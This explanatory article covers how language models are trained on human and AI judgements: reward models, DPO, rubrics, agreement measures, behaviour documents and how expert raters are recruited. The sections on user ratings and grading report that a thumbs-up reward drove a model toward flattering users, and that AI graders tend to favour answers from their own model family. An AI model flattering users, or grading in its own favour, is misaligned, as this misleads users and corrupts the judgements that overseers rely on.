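# Who selects the preferred answers used to train language models, and what happens when experts disagree

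## How does a judgement about an answer become a training signal?

A language model is a program that writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pre-training, after which it can continue almost any text plausibly. But a plausible continuation can be a bad answer. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. Developers want the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its replies.

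Developers rely heavily on human judgement to select the answers a model should give. People compare answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what those people preferred. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) still describes it as the dominant method. Anyone who judges answers in this way is a rater. An expert rater is one the developer chose for professional qualifications or experience in the field, such as a cardiologist who judges answers about heart disease.

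### From one choice to a score

Suppose a user asks whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with a blood-pressure tablet. The model generates text with some randomness, so it can produce two different answers to the same prompt. Answer A explains that the combination causes problems for some people and lists who should avoid it. Answer B tells the user to ask a pharmacist and adds little else. A rater reads both and picks A. The prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice form a preference pair.

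Raters often indicate how strongly they prefer an answer, not just which one they prefer. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from his course on RLHF, that raters for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale that ran from strong preference for one answer to strong preference for the other, with no option for a tie. But in practice almost everyone reduces such scales to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a hesitant choice and an emphatic one look the same in the data.

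*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is one of the fullest public accounts of the whole process, though it is now historical. It describes how OpenAI turned its GPT-3 model into InstructGPT with the help of about 40 contractors. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, which is an efficient way to collect comparisons because a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. The training set for this step covered about 33,000 prompts.

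Developers then use the pairs to fit a reward model, which is a second model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between the number and the raters' choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $A$ and $B$ are the two answers, and $A \succ B$ means that the rater prefers $A$. The reward model gives $A$ the score $r(x,A)$ and $B$ the score $r(x,B)$. The logistic function $\sigma$ converts the gap between the scores into a predicted probability that the rater prefers $A$. This probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $A$ scores 1 higher, and 88% when $A$ scores 2 higher.

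Developers fit the reward model by adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. They compute a loss for each pair, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$, and change the model to lower the average. If the model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is about 0.13. If it scores the chosen answer 2 points below, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is much larger.

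The predicted choices depend only on the gap between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to the ibuprofen question would leave them unchanged, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. If 70 out of 100 raters prefer A, the best-fitting gap is $\ln(70/30)$, or about 0.85. Pooling the raters' choices gives this same gap whether they all found the answers nearly equal or belonged to two camps with firm and opposite views.

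In the last step, the original model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels. The rater who picked A therefore influences answers to questions that no rater saw. This makes the method useful, but it also means that an odd judgement can affect answers to other questions.

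Developers don't raise the score without limit. They maximise the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $y$ is the answer, $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to that answer, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the starting model. Rafailov and colleagues explain why the penalty is there: the reward model is accurate only for answers that resemble those it learned from, and without a penalty the model can also collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

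In OpenAI's experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the contractors whose judgements they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of contractors left out of the training data 69.6% of the time. The contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the reward models matched a contractor's choice about as often as another contractor did.

### Training without a reward model, or without pairs

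Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which drops the separate reward model. For any given reward, the penalised objective above has a known best solution, and rearranging it expresses the reward in terms of the model itself, as $\beta \log (\pi / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, so the extra term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference between their rewards. This leaves a loss that developers can apply directly to the language model. Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, most strongly where the model currently has the order wrong. DPO simplifies the engineering but doesn't change who chooses the answers, and Coyne notes that almost all of his analysis of raters also applies to it.

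Other methods replace preference pairs with scores for individual answers. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates the reward from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for the particular prompt. An AI grader (a language model that judges answers in place of a human rater) checks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weight of those criteria divided by the total weight. If the only criterion is "the result matches the reference answer", the reward is 1 or 0. That works well for mathematics and code, where a program can do the checking. These methods can also be combined with preference pairs. Developers can label a correct solution "chosen" and an incorrect one "rejected" without a human rater, and *Open Rubric System* (2026) combines pairwise comparison with rubrics that adapt to the answers. The reward still depends on somebody's judgement, now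 expressed in the criteria, the weights or the reference answer.

### Measuring agreement

Whichever route developers take, they want to know whether a different rater would have given the same judgement. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters match, but it is easy to misread.

Suppose two raters each judge the same 200 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Each calls 80% of them acceptable, and the two raters agree on 75% of the answers.

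| | Rater 2: acceptable | Rater 2: unacceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1: acceptable | 135 | 25 | 160 |
| Rater 1: unacceptable | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Agreement on three items in four sounds respectable. But suppose both raters had ignored the answers and called 80% of them acceptable at random. They would both have said "acceptable" on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items and both "unacceptable" on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so chance alone gives 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters filled:

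$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = \frac{0.07}{0.32} \approx 0.22$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The table shows where the weakness lies. When Rater 1 rejects an answer, Rater 2 rejects it too in only 15 cases out of 40. If the point of the exercise is to catch dangerous medical advice, this matters far more than the 75%.

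A raw percentage therefore means little without the base rate, the share of items that fall in each category. Had each rater accepted only half of the answers, the same 75% would have given a kappa of 0.50. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, point out that kappa can be close to 0 even when raw agreement is 85%, especially if the cases are much alike. OpenAI's 72.6% looks better after correcting for chance. With two answers in random order and no ties, chance agreement is about 50%, so the corrected figure is about 0.45, roughly twice that of the raters in the table, even though their raw percentage was higher. A low kappa doesn't prove that raters were careless, because when nearly every answer is good, they have few real differences to agree about.

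Statisticians disagree about what "chance" should mean. Kappa calculates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that this lets systematic disagreement, where one rater consistently applies a stricter standard, inflate the result. If the 200 answers still include 135 joint acceptances and 15 joint rejections, but Rater 1 accepts and Rater 2 rejects all 50 of the others, raw agreement is still 75%, yet kappa rises from 0.22 to 0.29. Vanbelle and colleagues treat the allowance for each rater's style as a reason to use kappa when comparing different raters. For data that will train or grade a model, Hayes and Krippendorff's objection seems stronger, since a label that depends on which rater received the item is a problem however consistent that rater is.

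Their preferred measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which pools all the raters' judgements to set the baseline. It stays at 0.22 in both versions of the example. Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives another example, in which two observers agree on six of ten items. They disagree on 40% of items, and chance alone would produce about 44%, so alpha is only 0.095. Social scientists commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and draw tentative conclusions from data with an alpha between about 0.67 and 0.8.

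Alpha also handles any number of raters, missing data, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five observers rated newspaper articles on a four-step scale, and most of their disagreements were by a single step. Alpha was 0.76 when smaller disagreements counted less than larger ones, and 0.48 when all disagreements counted equally.

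For numerical scores, such as marks out of ten, researchers often measure agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation (ICC). The absolute-agreement version is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, rather than from differences between raters or random error. It falls if one rater always marks two points lower than a colleague. Another version measures only consistency and is unaffected by a constant difference like this.

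A published ICC may describe the reliability of one rater's scores or of the average of several raters' scores, and the difference can be large. In *A critical appraisal of guidelines and recommendations*, four reviewers scored medical guidelines. The same scores gave a mean ICC of 0.73 for a single reviewer and 0.91 for the average of all four. If each training label comes from one rater, the single-rater ICC is the relevant one.

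Small samples add uncertainty to all of these measures. Vanbelle and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of fetal heart rate as normal or abnormal. Kappa is 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.67. Most of the disagreement comes from one obstetrician, who calls 60% of the recordings abnormal, while the others range from 30% to 45%. Without that obstetrician, kappa is 0.75. A single summary figure would not reveal the outlier, or show whether that person is wrong or is the only one applying the right threshold.

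### Judgements for training and judgements for testing

Developers can use a rater's judgement to change the model through training, or only to calculate a reported test score, which they may later act on. The task can look identical to the rater, who reads an answer and judges it in both cases.

Ouyang and colleagues kept training and evaluation separate by testing on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. They also hired a separate group of raters who produced no training data, and these raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original contractors did. The contractors put helpfulness to the user first during training but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, so the same person could properly prefer one answer in training and the other in evaluation.

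Grading criteria written for a test can also be used in training. HealthBench is a test made of 5,000 clinical conversations, with criteria written by physicians. In one experiment, Gunjal and colleagues used 3,500 of its prompts for training, with the physicians' criteria as a source of reward, and held back another 1,000 prompts and their criteria to test the result.

The distinction limits what outsiders can conclude about expert disagreement. Researchers can often examine the judgements behind a published test, but training data is less open. Lambert calls the collection and processing of preference data the most opaque part of modern training after the pre-training stage, and says that companies do not normally release the instructions they give their raters. A low kappa among physicians on a public test is good evidence that physicians disagree about such answers, but it does not show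 how often the raters behind a commercial model disagreed or how the company handled their disagreements.

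## Who sets the standard that preferred answers must meet?

The instructions that companies keep private matter because raters seldom judge answers purely by their own standards. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions that InstructGPT's contractors followed and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. The researchers acknowledged that they had aligned the model partly to their own preferences and, by extension, to OpenAI's.

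The company's standard can differ from a rater's own taste. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company. One answer notes that the industry is heavily regulated and then provides the plan. Another insists on raising ethical questions first. OpenAI marks the first as compliant and the second as a violation, because it wants the model to assume good intentions and not to moralise. Many thoughtful people would prefer the second answer, but a rater whose guidelines follow OpenAI's rule should choose the first.

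Before a rule like this affects a label, some staff usually settle the policy and others summarise it in a behaviour document, which is a company's written account of how its model should act. Somebody then turns it into guidelines for human raters, a rubric, or a prompt for an AI grader.

### Who writes the behaviour documents

OpenAI's behaviour document is the Model Spec. The company published the first version in 2024 and the current one on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. The current version groups its guidance under five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

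OpenAI keeps the highest level of authority for itself. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within both sets of limits. Below the fixed rules are defaults that developers or users can change. For example, a user who asks the model to roast them should generally get a roast, even though a low-ranking default discourages abuse. To judge which of two answers is better, a rater therefore needs to know who asked for what and how OpenAI ranked the rule in question.

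OpenAI describes an open internal process for writing its Model Spec. Any employee can comment or propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and staff from research, product, safety, legal, communications and other departments weigh in. A "broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final wording. OpenAI doesn't name these people or explain what happens when they can't agree, though it reports that real consensus is often possible once they write the trade-offs down precisely. Outsiders contribute through feedback forms, published criticism and consultations. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, for example, mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people.

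OpenAI also says that much of the drafting is translation, in which the writers simplify and organise existing work on behaviour, safety and policy. This suggests that some of the important choices are made before the document is written; others are made afterwards. OpenAI said in the version from a year earlier, *Model Spec* (2025), that the public text was fully consistent with the intended behaviour but might not include every detail.

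Anthropic calls its behaviour document a constitution. The company published a long new version, *Claude's Constitution*, in January 2026 and named Amanda Askell, who leads its work on Claude's character, as the main author. Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts, and Chris Olah, Jared Kaplan and Holden Karnofsky also contributed. Anthropic sought comments from outside experts and from earlier Claude models. It also trains Claude on more specific guidelines, but the constitution has final authority if the two conflict.

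In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's document as principles and rules of action and Anthropic's as an account of character and virtue, and thinks the October revision widened the gap. A rule about tobacco companies is fairly easy to turn into a line in a rubric, while a description of good character probably requires more judgment from whoever applies it, which at Anthropic is often Claude.

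### How the companies use these documents in training

OpenAI says that it trains models to follow the Model Spec and tests them against it, but that no single method can teach everything in it. Instruction-following, safety limits and personality often need different techniques. One is deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about the text of the company's safety rules before it answers (Guan et al., *Deliberative Alignment*, 2024). Part of the training uses an AI grader that is given the relevant rules and scores answers for compliance, so the company's text directly affects the reward.

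Anthropic has been more explicit about preference data. When it released its new constitution, it said that Claude uses the document to construct several kinds of training data, including conversations in which the constitution is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. Claude ranks those answers against a standard that Anthropic's staff set.

Neither document reliably shows the standard used to train a model already on the market. A preference pair from 2025 reflects the guidelines its rater had that year. OpenAI usually writes the Model Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and training can lag behind it or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. After the October revision, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI's current models did not yet fully reflect the new text and that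 the company was exploring new ways to train the principles into them.

### Human raters following guidelines

A behaviour document is too general to settle most comparisons. OpenAI itself says that "be honest" is a good value but not a complete decision procedure. Guidelines are meant to help raters decide, for example, whether it is worse for a medical answer to omit a minor warning or to bury every warning in six paragraphs.

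The company can then check whether its raters have understood. Its designers judge a sample of answers themselves, and Coyne calls these judgements gold labels. Raters judge the same sample, and the company can correct or remove those who differ from the gold labels too often. The remaining raters then judge answers that the designers never see. Coyne describes raters in this role as an extension of the designers, who lack the time to judge everything themselves. The designers therefore have no reason to defer to a rater they think is wrong.

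This works well enough when the designers know the subject. But suppose a company requires 85% agreement with 100 gold labels on questions about heart disease. A cardiologist who believes the designers got 20 of the labels wrong, and answers accordingly, can score at most 80% and will fail. Someone with no medical training who has studied the guidelines closely might score 90% and pass. A high score shows only that a rater has learned the company's standard, which may itself be wrong.

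The wording of the question also matters. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with questions that ask what raters believe is true, given their own knowledge. The cardiologist could honestly pick a different answer for each. An outsider who doesn't know the wording can't tell whether "cardiologists chose this answer" means they gave their professional opinion or their reading of a policy.

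Examples explain much of what a standard means. OpenAI tries to choose examples for its Model Spec that fall near difficult decision boundaries, and it usually includes both a good and a bad answer. But thezvi complains that many of the new examples have overdetermined answers, meaning that several considerations all point the same way. In one, a user asks the model to order pad thai, and an old email about another restaurant mentions the user's severe peanut allergy. In the good answer, the model checks with the user before ordering. It is odd, thezvi notes, for someone with a severe peanut allergy to order a dish that normally comes with crushed peanuts. If the complaint is right, the people who write guidelines and grader prompts have to work out the hard cases themselves, and in effect they help write the standard.

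### AI graders applying written principles

Human judgement is slow and expensive, so developers also have language models apply the standard. In the best-known early example, *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train a harmless assistant without any human labels for harmfulness.

The researchers began with a model that was already helpful and gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. They then showed the model one of 16 written principles, asked it to criticise its own answer and had it write a better one. They trained the model on the improved answers. In the second stage, the trained model wrote two answers to each prompt. An AI grader received the prompt, both answers and one principle drawn at random, and the researchers recorded how much probability it gave to each choice. They fitted a reward model to more than 180,000 of these comparisons,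 together with human judgements of helpfulness, and used it to train the model further by reinforcement learning.

A few sentences therefore determined what counted as harmless in a very large number of comparisons. Bai and colleagues said they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research purposes, and that a wider group of people should develop them in future. The method is easier for outsiders to inspect, because they can read all 16 principles but not the private reasoning behind 180,000 human choices. But the principles don't fully specify the result. If a principle asks for the less harmful answer and one answer is blunt while the other is evasive, the grader's choice depends on what it learned about harm in its earlier training.

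### Rubrics and the weight of each criterion

Rubrics give graders less discretion by replacing one broad question with many narrow ones, but someone still has to decide how many points each criterion is worth.

Take the earlier question about ibuprofen and a blood-pressure tablet. Suppose a doctor writes three criteria:

- Explains which people face a higher risk from the combination: +5
- Advises the user to check with a pharmacist or doctor: +3
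- Recommends a dose without asking about kidney disease: −4

The maximum is 8, because a perfect answer meets the first two criteria and avoids the third. An answer that explains the risks but recommends a dose meets the first and third, and scores 5 − 4 = 1 out of 8. If a second doctor accepts every criterion but sets the penalty at −8, because a wrong dose could injure someone, the same answer scores −3.

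| Answer | Criteria met | Score with −4 penalty | Score with −8 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the risks, recommends a dose | First and third | 1 | −3 |
| Explains the risks, advises a check, recommends a dose | All three | 4 | 0 |
| Only advises a check | Second | 3 | 3 |

The two doctors agree about every fact in the table, but the first doctor's rubric ranks the fullest answer first, while the second doctor's ranks the brief, cautious one first. The two answers tie at a penalty of −5, which is where the top rank switches from one to the other.

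Many reinforcement learning methods compare several answers to one prompt and reinforce those that score above the average. With the first doctor's weights, the average is about 2.7, so training favours both the fullest answer and the cautious one. With the second doctor's weights, the average is 0, so training favours only the cautious answer. Over thousands of prompts, the second set of weights would push a model towards saying less. The developer also chooses whether to treat negative scores as zero, in which case the −3 answer counts the same as one that scored 0.

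Counting every criterion equally is also a judgement about weights. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach in a test of Chinese medical answers built at Alibaba with 141 physicians. The test contains 2,500 cases, each with 30 criteria that an answer either meets or misses. Some criteria concern specific drugs, doses or laboratory thresholds, while others cover communication and safety more generally and recur across cases. The researchers acknowledge that equal points don't reflect how serious different errors are, and they leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

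They also had to decide how many criteria an answer must meet to be good enough. They asked physicians to answer 285 of the cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, the answers met only 10.19 of the 30 criteria, so the researchers set the threshold at 10. An answer that meets nine criteria scores zero, one that meets ten scores 1/21 of the maximum, and each further criterion adds another 1/21.

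The median physician answer met nine criteria, so at least half of the physicians' own answers would score zero on a scale that the researchers calibrated from them. Those answers may still have been good advice, because a doctor writing a reply may leave out plenty that a colleague would put on a list of 30 desirable points. But the result shows how much a rubric can differ from ordinary professional practice, even when qualified physicians write both the rubric and the answers. A model trained on such a rubric would learn to cover the list, and might give longer answers than most doctors would.

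The choice of AI grader also affects the score. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 as their main grader. It judged one criterion at a time, returning "true" or "false" with a short reason, and the researchers counted garbled replies as missed criteria. They also trained a smaller grader on more than 50,000 decisions by physicians, but chose GPT-5.1 partly because it was stricter. Another advantage was that they had not trained it on the physicians' labels. Still, this means that an American company's model judges whether an answer meets a Chinese physician's criterion.

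Experts don't always write the rubric. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write the criteria for their main medical and scientific training sets, using reference answers as a guide. A person still chose the reference answers and the prompt that asked for a rubric, but a doctor may not have considered whether an answer should lose four points or eight for a missing warning.

### Users' clicks and ratings

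Ordinary users seem to be the exception, because nobody gives them guidelines. A user who presses the thumbs-up button applies whatever standard they like. The developer can then train a reward model on these clicks.

The company decides how much users' approval counts. Suppose an honest answer scores 2 on the company's main reward and has a 20% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer scores 1 and has an 80% chance. If the company adds the reward and the probability, the honest answer wins 2.2 to 1.8. If it doubles the weight on thumbs-up, the flattering answer wins 2.6 to 2.4, even though users behave the same way.

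OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that an update to its GPT-4o model had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

The current Model Spec gives users more say over style than over substance. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of its detailed style guidance because preferences vary by person, language and culture, and that it treats users' comments and context as evidence of what they prefer. This guidance covers how a model should adapt to each user and doesn't explain how OpenAI uses ratings in training. OpenAI is stricter about objectivity. Users can explicitly ask for a point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one just because it guesses they would like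 it. In its March account, OpenAI also cited a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. Outsiders would need to see the actual rewards to check this.

### What companies disclose

Companies disclose far more about the principles their models should follow than about the guidelines, rubrics and graders used to apply them. Anyone can read OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, and OpenAI has released a set of tests that check its models' behaviour against the Model Spec section by section. Those tests can show that a model breaks a rule, but not whether the cause was a vague guideline, a badly weighted rubric or a grader that misread the rule.

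Information about the lower layers is patchy. Coyne surveyed landmark papers on RLHF and related methods and found that technical reports often give only partial or implicit reasons for how developers chose, instructed and checked their raters, and sometimes give none. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives more detail than most, including the number of clinicians who helped and the kinds of work they did, but it omits the text of the guides that defined a good answer. Most of the missing details are ones that would let an outsider work out how a label was produced, such as the question on the rater's screen, the points for each criterion, the grader's prompt, and the proportion of labels that came from people.

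OpenAI defends some of this by saying that the Model Spec describes the behaviour it wants and not every detail of how it produces that behaviour, since the methods may change while the aim stays the same. That is a reasonable argument for leaving out technical formats and training recipes. It is weaker for rater guidelines and rubric weights, because changing a penalty from −4 to −8 changes which answer the company is asking for. Zheng and colleagues show that these details can be published for a test, since they describe how physicians wrote their criteria and include the full prompts for their graders. No comparable account exists for the rewards used to train a leading commercial model.

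## How are the raters and experts chosen?

To find contractors to apply InstructGPT's standard for preferred answers, Ouyang and colleagues used Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a firm that supplies training data.

### OpenAI's screening test

Some users' prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so the researchers wanted raters who would notice toxic or harmful text. They assessed candidates in four ways:

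- Candidates flagged sensitive text, and the researchers measured how often the flags matched their own.
- Candidates ranked several answers to a prompt by quality, and the researchers again measured agreement with their own rankings.
- Candidates wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored out of seven.
- Candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech.

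The researchers included the last question because they wanted a team that could recognise offence to many groups, but they could not legally hire by demographic group. They aimed for 75% agreement on the flags and rankings and an average score of six for the written answers, but these were soft cut-offs and the final choice was subjective.

Nineteen of the 40 or so contractors later answered a voluntary survey. The most common nationalities among them were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. Nearly 90% had a university degree, and none had a doctorate. The researchers generally told raters to skip answers that required expertise they lacked. The screen tested sensitivity and agreement with the researchers, but not knowledge of medicine or law.

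Developers commonly screen raters by agreement, much as in the gold-label checks described earlier. They also test whether raters agree with each other, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey of the field. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that some researchers select the raters who agree with them most as "super raters".

### How screening hides disagreement

A screen like this removes some disagreement before anyone records it. Suppose a company tests doctors on 100 pairs of answers about heart disease. On 70 pairs, all the doctors make the same choice as the researchers. On the other 30, 60% of the doctors always prefer the more cautious answer, as the researchers do, and 40% always prefer the more direct one. Two doctors picked at random will agree on about 86% of the pairs, on average. But the doctors who prefer direct answers match the researchers on only 70%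 of the pairs, so a 75% cut-off excludes all of them and leaves only doctors who agree with each other on every pair.

If a company rejects candidates who disagree with the others, it could truthfully report perfect agreement among its raters, even on questions that divide the profession. To interpret that result, an outsider would need to know how often the rejected candidates agreed with the others, and on which questions.

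InstructGPT's screened contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, while a separate group that took no screening test agreed 77.3% of the time. This doesn't prove that screening had no effect, because a fair test would compare hired and rejected candidates on the same answers. The 75% cut-off was demanding. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a typical researcher might have narrowly failed a test with that cut-off on that task.

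Screening is less visible on crowd platforms, where people sign up for small online tasks. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) examines Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where clients often accept only workers whose earlier clients approved nearly all their work. Some clients reject work automatically or without explanation. Workers therefore have a reason to give the answer the client probably expects, and those who often give unexpected answers may no longer qualify for tasks.

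### Professionals and the GDPval test

The contractors of 2022 could tell a clear answer from a muddled one, but developers increasingly wanted answers that a professional would accept. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese translation of an investigation for The Verge and New York Magazine, attributes the change to worries in the industry that chatbots trained on ordinary ratings had learned to sound clever without becoming reliable. A program can check whether code runs but can't easily check a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies therefore began paying professionals to define good work in their fields.

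The best-documented example of expert selection comes from a test, not from training data. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measures how well models perform tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and engineering. OpenAI recruited professionals to write 1,320 tasks from their own experience. Each task consists of a request and the finished work a professional produced for it, and this work takes about seven hours on average.

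OpenAI required these professionals to have at least four years' experience in their occupation, and they averaged 14. It also looked for a record of promotion, recognition and management. Applicants had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz, and fewer than 10% went on to contribute tasks.

Each task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. A generalist checked that it met the project's requirements. Someone from the occupation checked that it was realistic and that a colleague could complete it with the information provided. Another reviewer kept returning it to its writer until it was good enough. These reviews covered the task, not the models' answers to it.

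Most reviewers came from the same pool of professionals. OpenAI's researchers first read all the tasks and promoted the experts whose work seemed consistently good. The most skilled became lead reviewers, who helped promote others. Professionals who shared the researchers' idea of a good task therefore gained influence over later tasks, even though the researchers probably lacked experience in some of the 44 occupations.

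OpenAI hired additional experts to grade the models on 220 of the tasks. The paper gives less detail about how OpenAI screened these graders. Each grader saw the request and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's version. The first time experts graded a task, they took 109 minutes on average. The comparisons were not perfectly blind, because some models have a recognisable style and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

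The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, but this isn't quite the raw agreement described earlier. The researchers gave each verdict a score $H$, which was 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two experts, agreement was

$$A = 1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

If one expert preferred the model and the other called a tie, their agreement counted as one half. If one expert chose the model, a second chose the human and a third called a tie, the average agreement across the three pairs would be one third, although no two experts gave the same verdict.

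The 71% also includes agreement by chance. GPT-4o, one of the weaker models, won only 12.5% of its comparisons. If there were no ties, two people who each picked GPT-4o at random 12.5% of the time would agree 78% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues note that agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work was easier to distinguish and less likely to win. They say that kappa and alpha apply less directly because the study's scores are ordered, but this is a weak reason for leaving out alpha, which can handle ordered scales.

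In a follow-up, different experts reviewed cases in which GPT-5 had lost to the human professional. In about 23% of their ratings, they reversed the original verdict and judged GPT-5's work better. In around 29%, they judged it bad or catastrophic, and their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". A record of only wins and losses would count both a slightly weaker spreadsheet and a dangerous diagnosis as losses, without showing the difference in severity.

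OpenAI built an AI grader from GPT-5 that agreed with the experts 66% of the time, close to the rate at which the experts agreed with each other. The grader did less well on answers from OpenAI's stronger models, which the researchers link to evidence that language models often favour their own answers. OpenAI also excluded 12 tasks that the grader couldn't grade reliably, for example because it had no internet access, and still recommends human experts for the main results.

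### Firms that recruit experts

AI companies often find professionals through specialist firms. Mercor began in 2023 by matching technology companies with engineers abroad, and moved into training data when AI developers asked it to find professionals. According to *Job seekers find a new source of income*, a Wall Street Journal report published in Mint, the firm is valued at $10 billion and its past and present clients include OpenAI and Anthropic.

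The firms advertise their experts in ways that are hard to compare. 凤凰网 reports that Mercor claims about 30,000 professionals work through its platform each week, while Scale AI claims more than 700,000 people with at least a college degree. Surge AI's publicity mentions Supreme Court litigators and platinum-selling musicians. A college degree would not have been enough to write tasks for GDPval, and a list of impressive members doesn't show who judged a particular answer.

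Pay depends heavily on the field. In July 2026, Claru's *Instruction Following Data Labeler* (2026) advertised $20 to $35 an hour for checking whether answers followed users' instructions. Mint reports that Mercor pays poets up to $150 and dermatologists up to $250. In October, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters advertising $400 an hour for lawyers.

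Those rates don't imply a full-time income, because many contractors probably work part-time or irregularly. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That averages about $133 each, or 80 minutes' work at $100 an hour.

The same figures weaken the case for asking only one rater. Ouyang and colleagues collected a single judgement on most comparisons to save money. GDPval estimates that one expert review takes 109 minutes and costs $86 at median wages. At that price, getting three expert opinions on each of the 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would cost about $8.5 million, roughly what Mercor pays out in two days. Highly paid specialists would cost more, but grading a short answer should take much less time.

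Mercor uses an AI to interview applicants. Contrary Research, an investor's research site, describes a 20-minute video interview in which the AI asks about the applicant's résumé and uses follow-up questions to assess expertise and reasoning. Applicants can retake it up to three times, and some roles also require a written exercise with rubrics. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* gives the example of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. She described a real case to the AI, which asked for more about the parent, much as her human supervisors would have. Two weeks later, she was working on her first tasks.

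The interview may also reward a polished manner. bianet's *Humans in the machine* reports that AI interviewers in this industry note filler words and speaking speed, and treat cadence and enunciation as signs of logical thinking. If so, an excellent doctor who speaks hesitantly could fail. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, but a low acceptance rate doesn't show that the people it accepts are better at judging answers.

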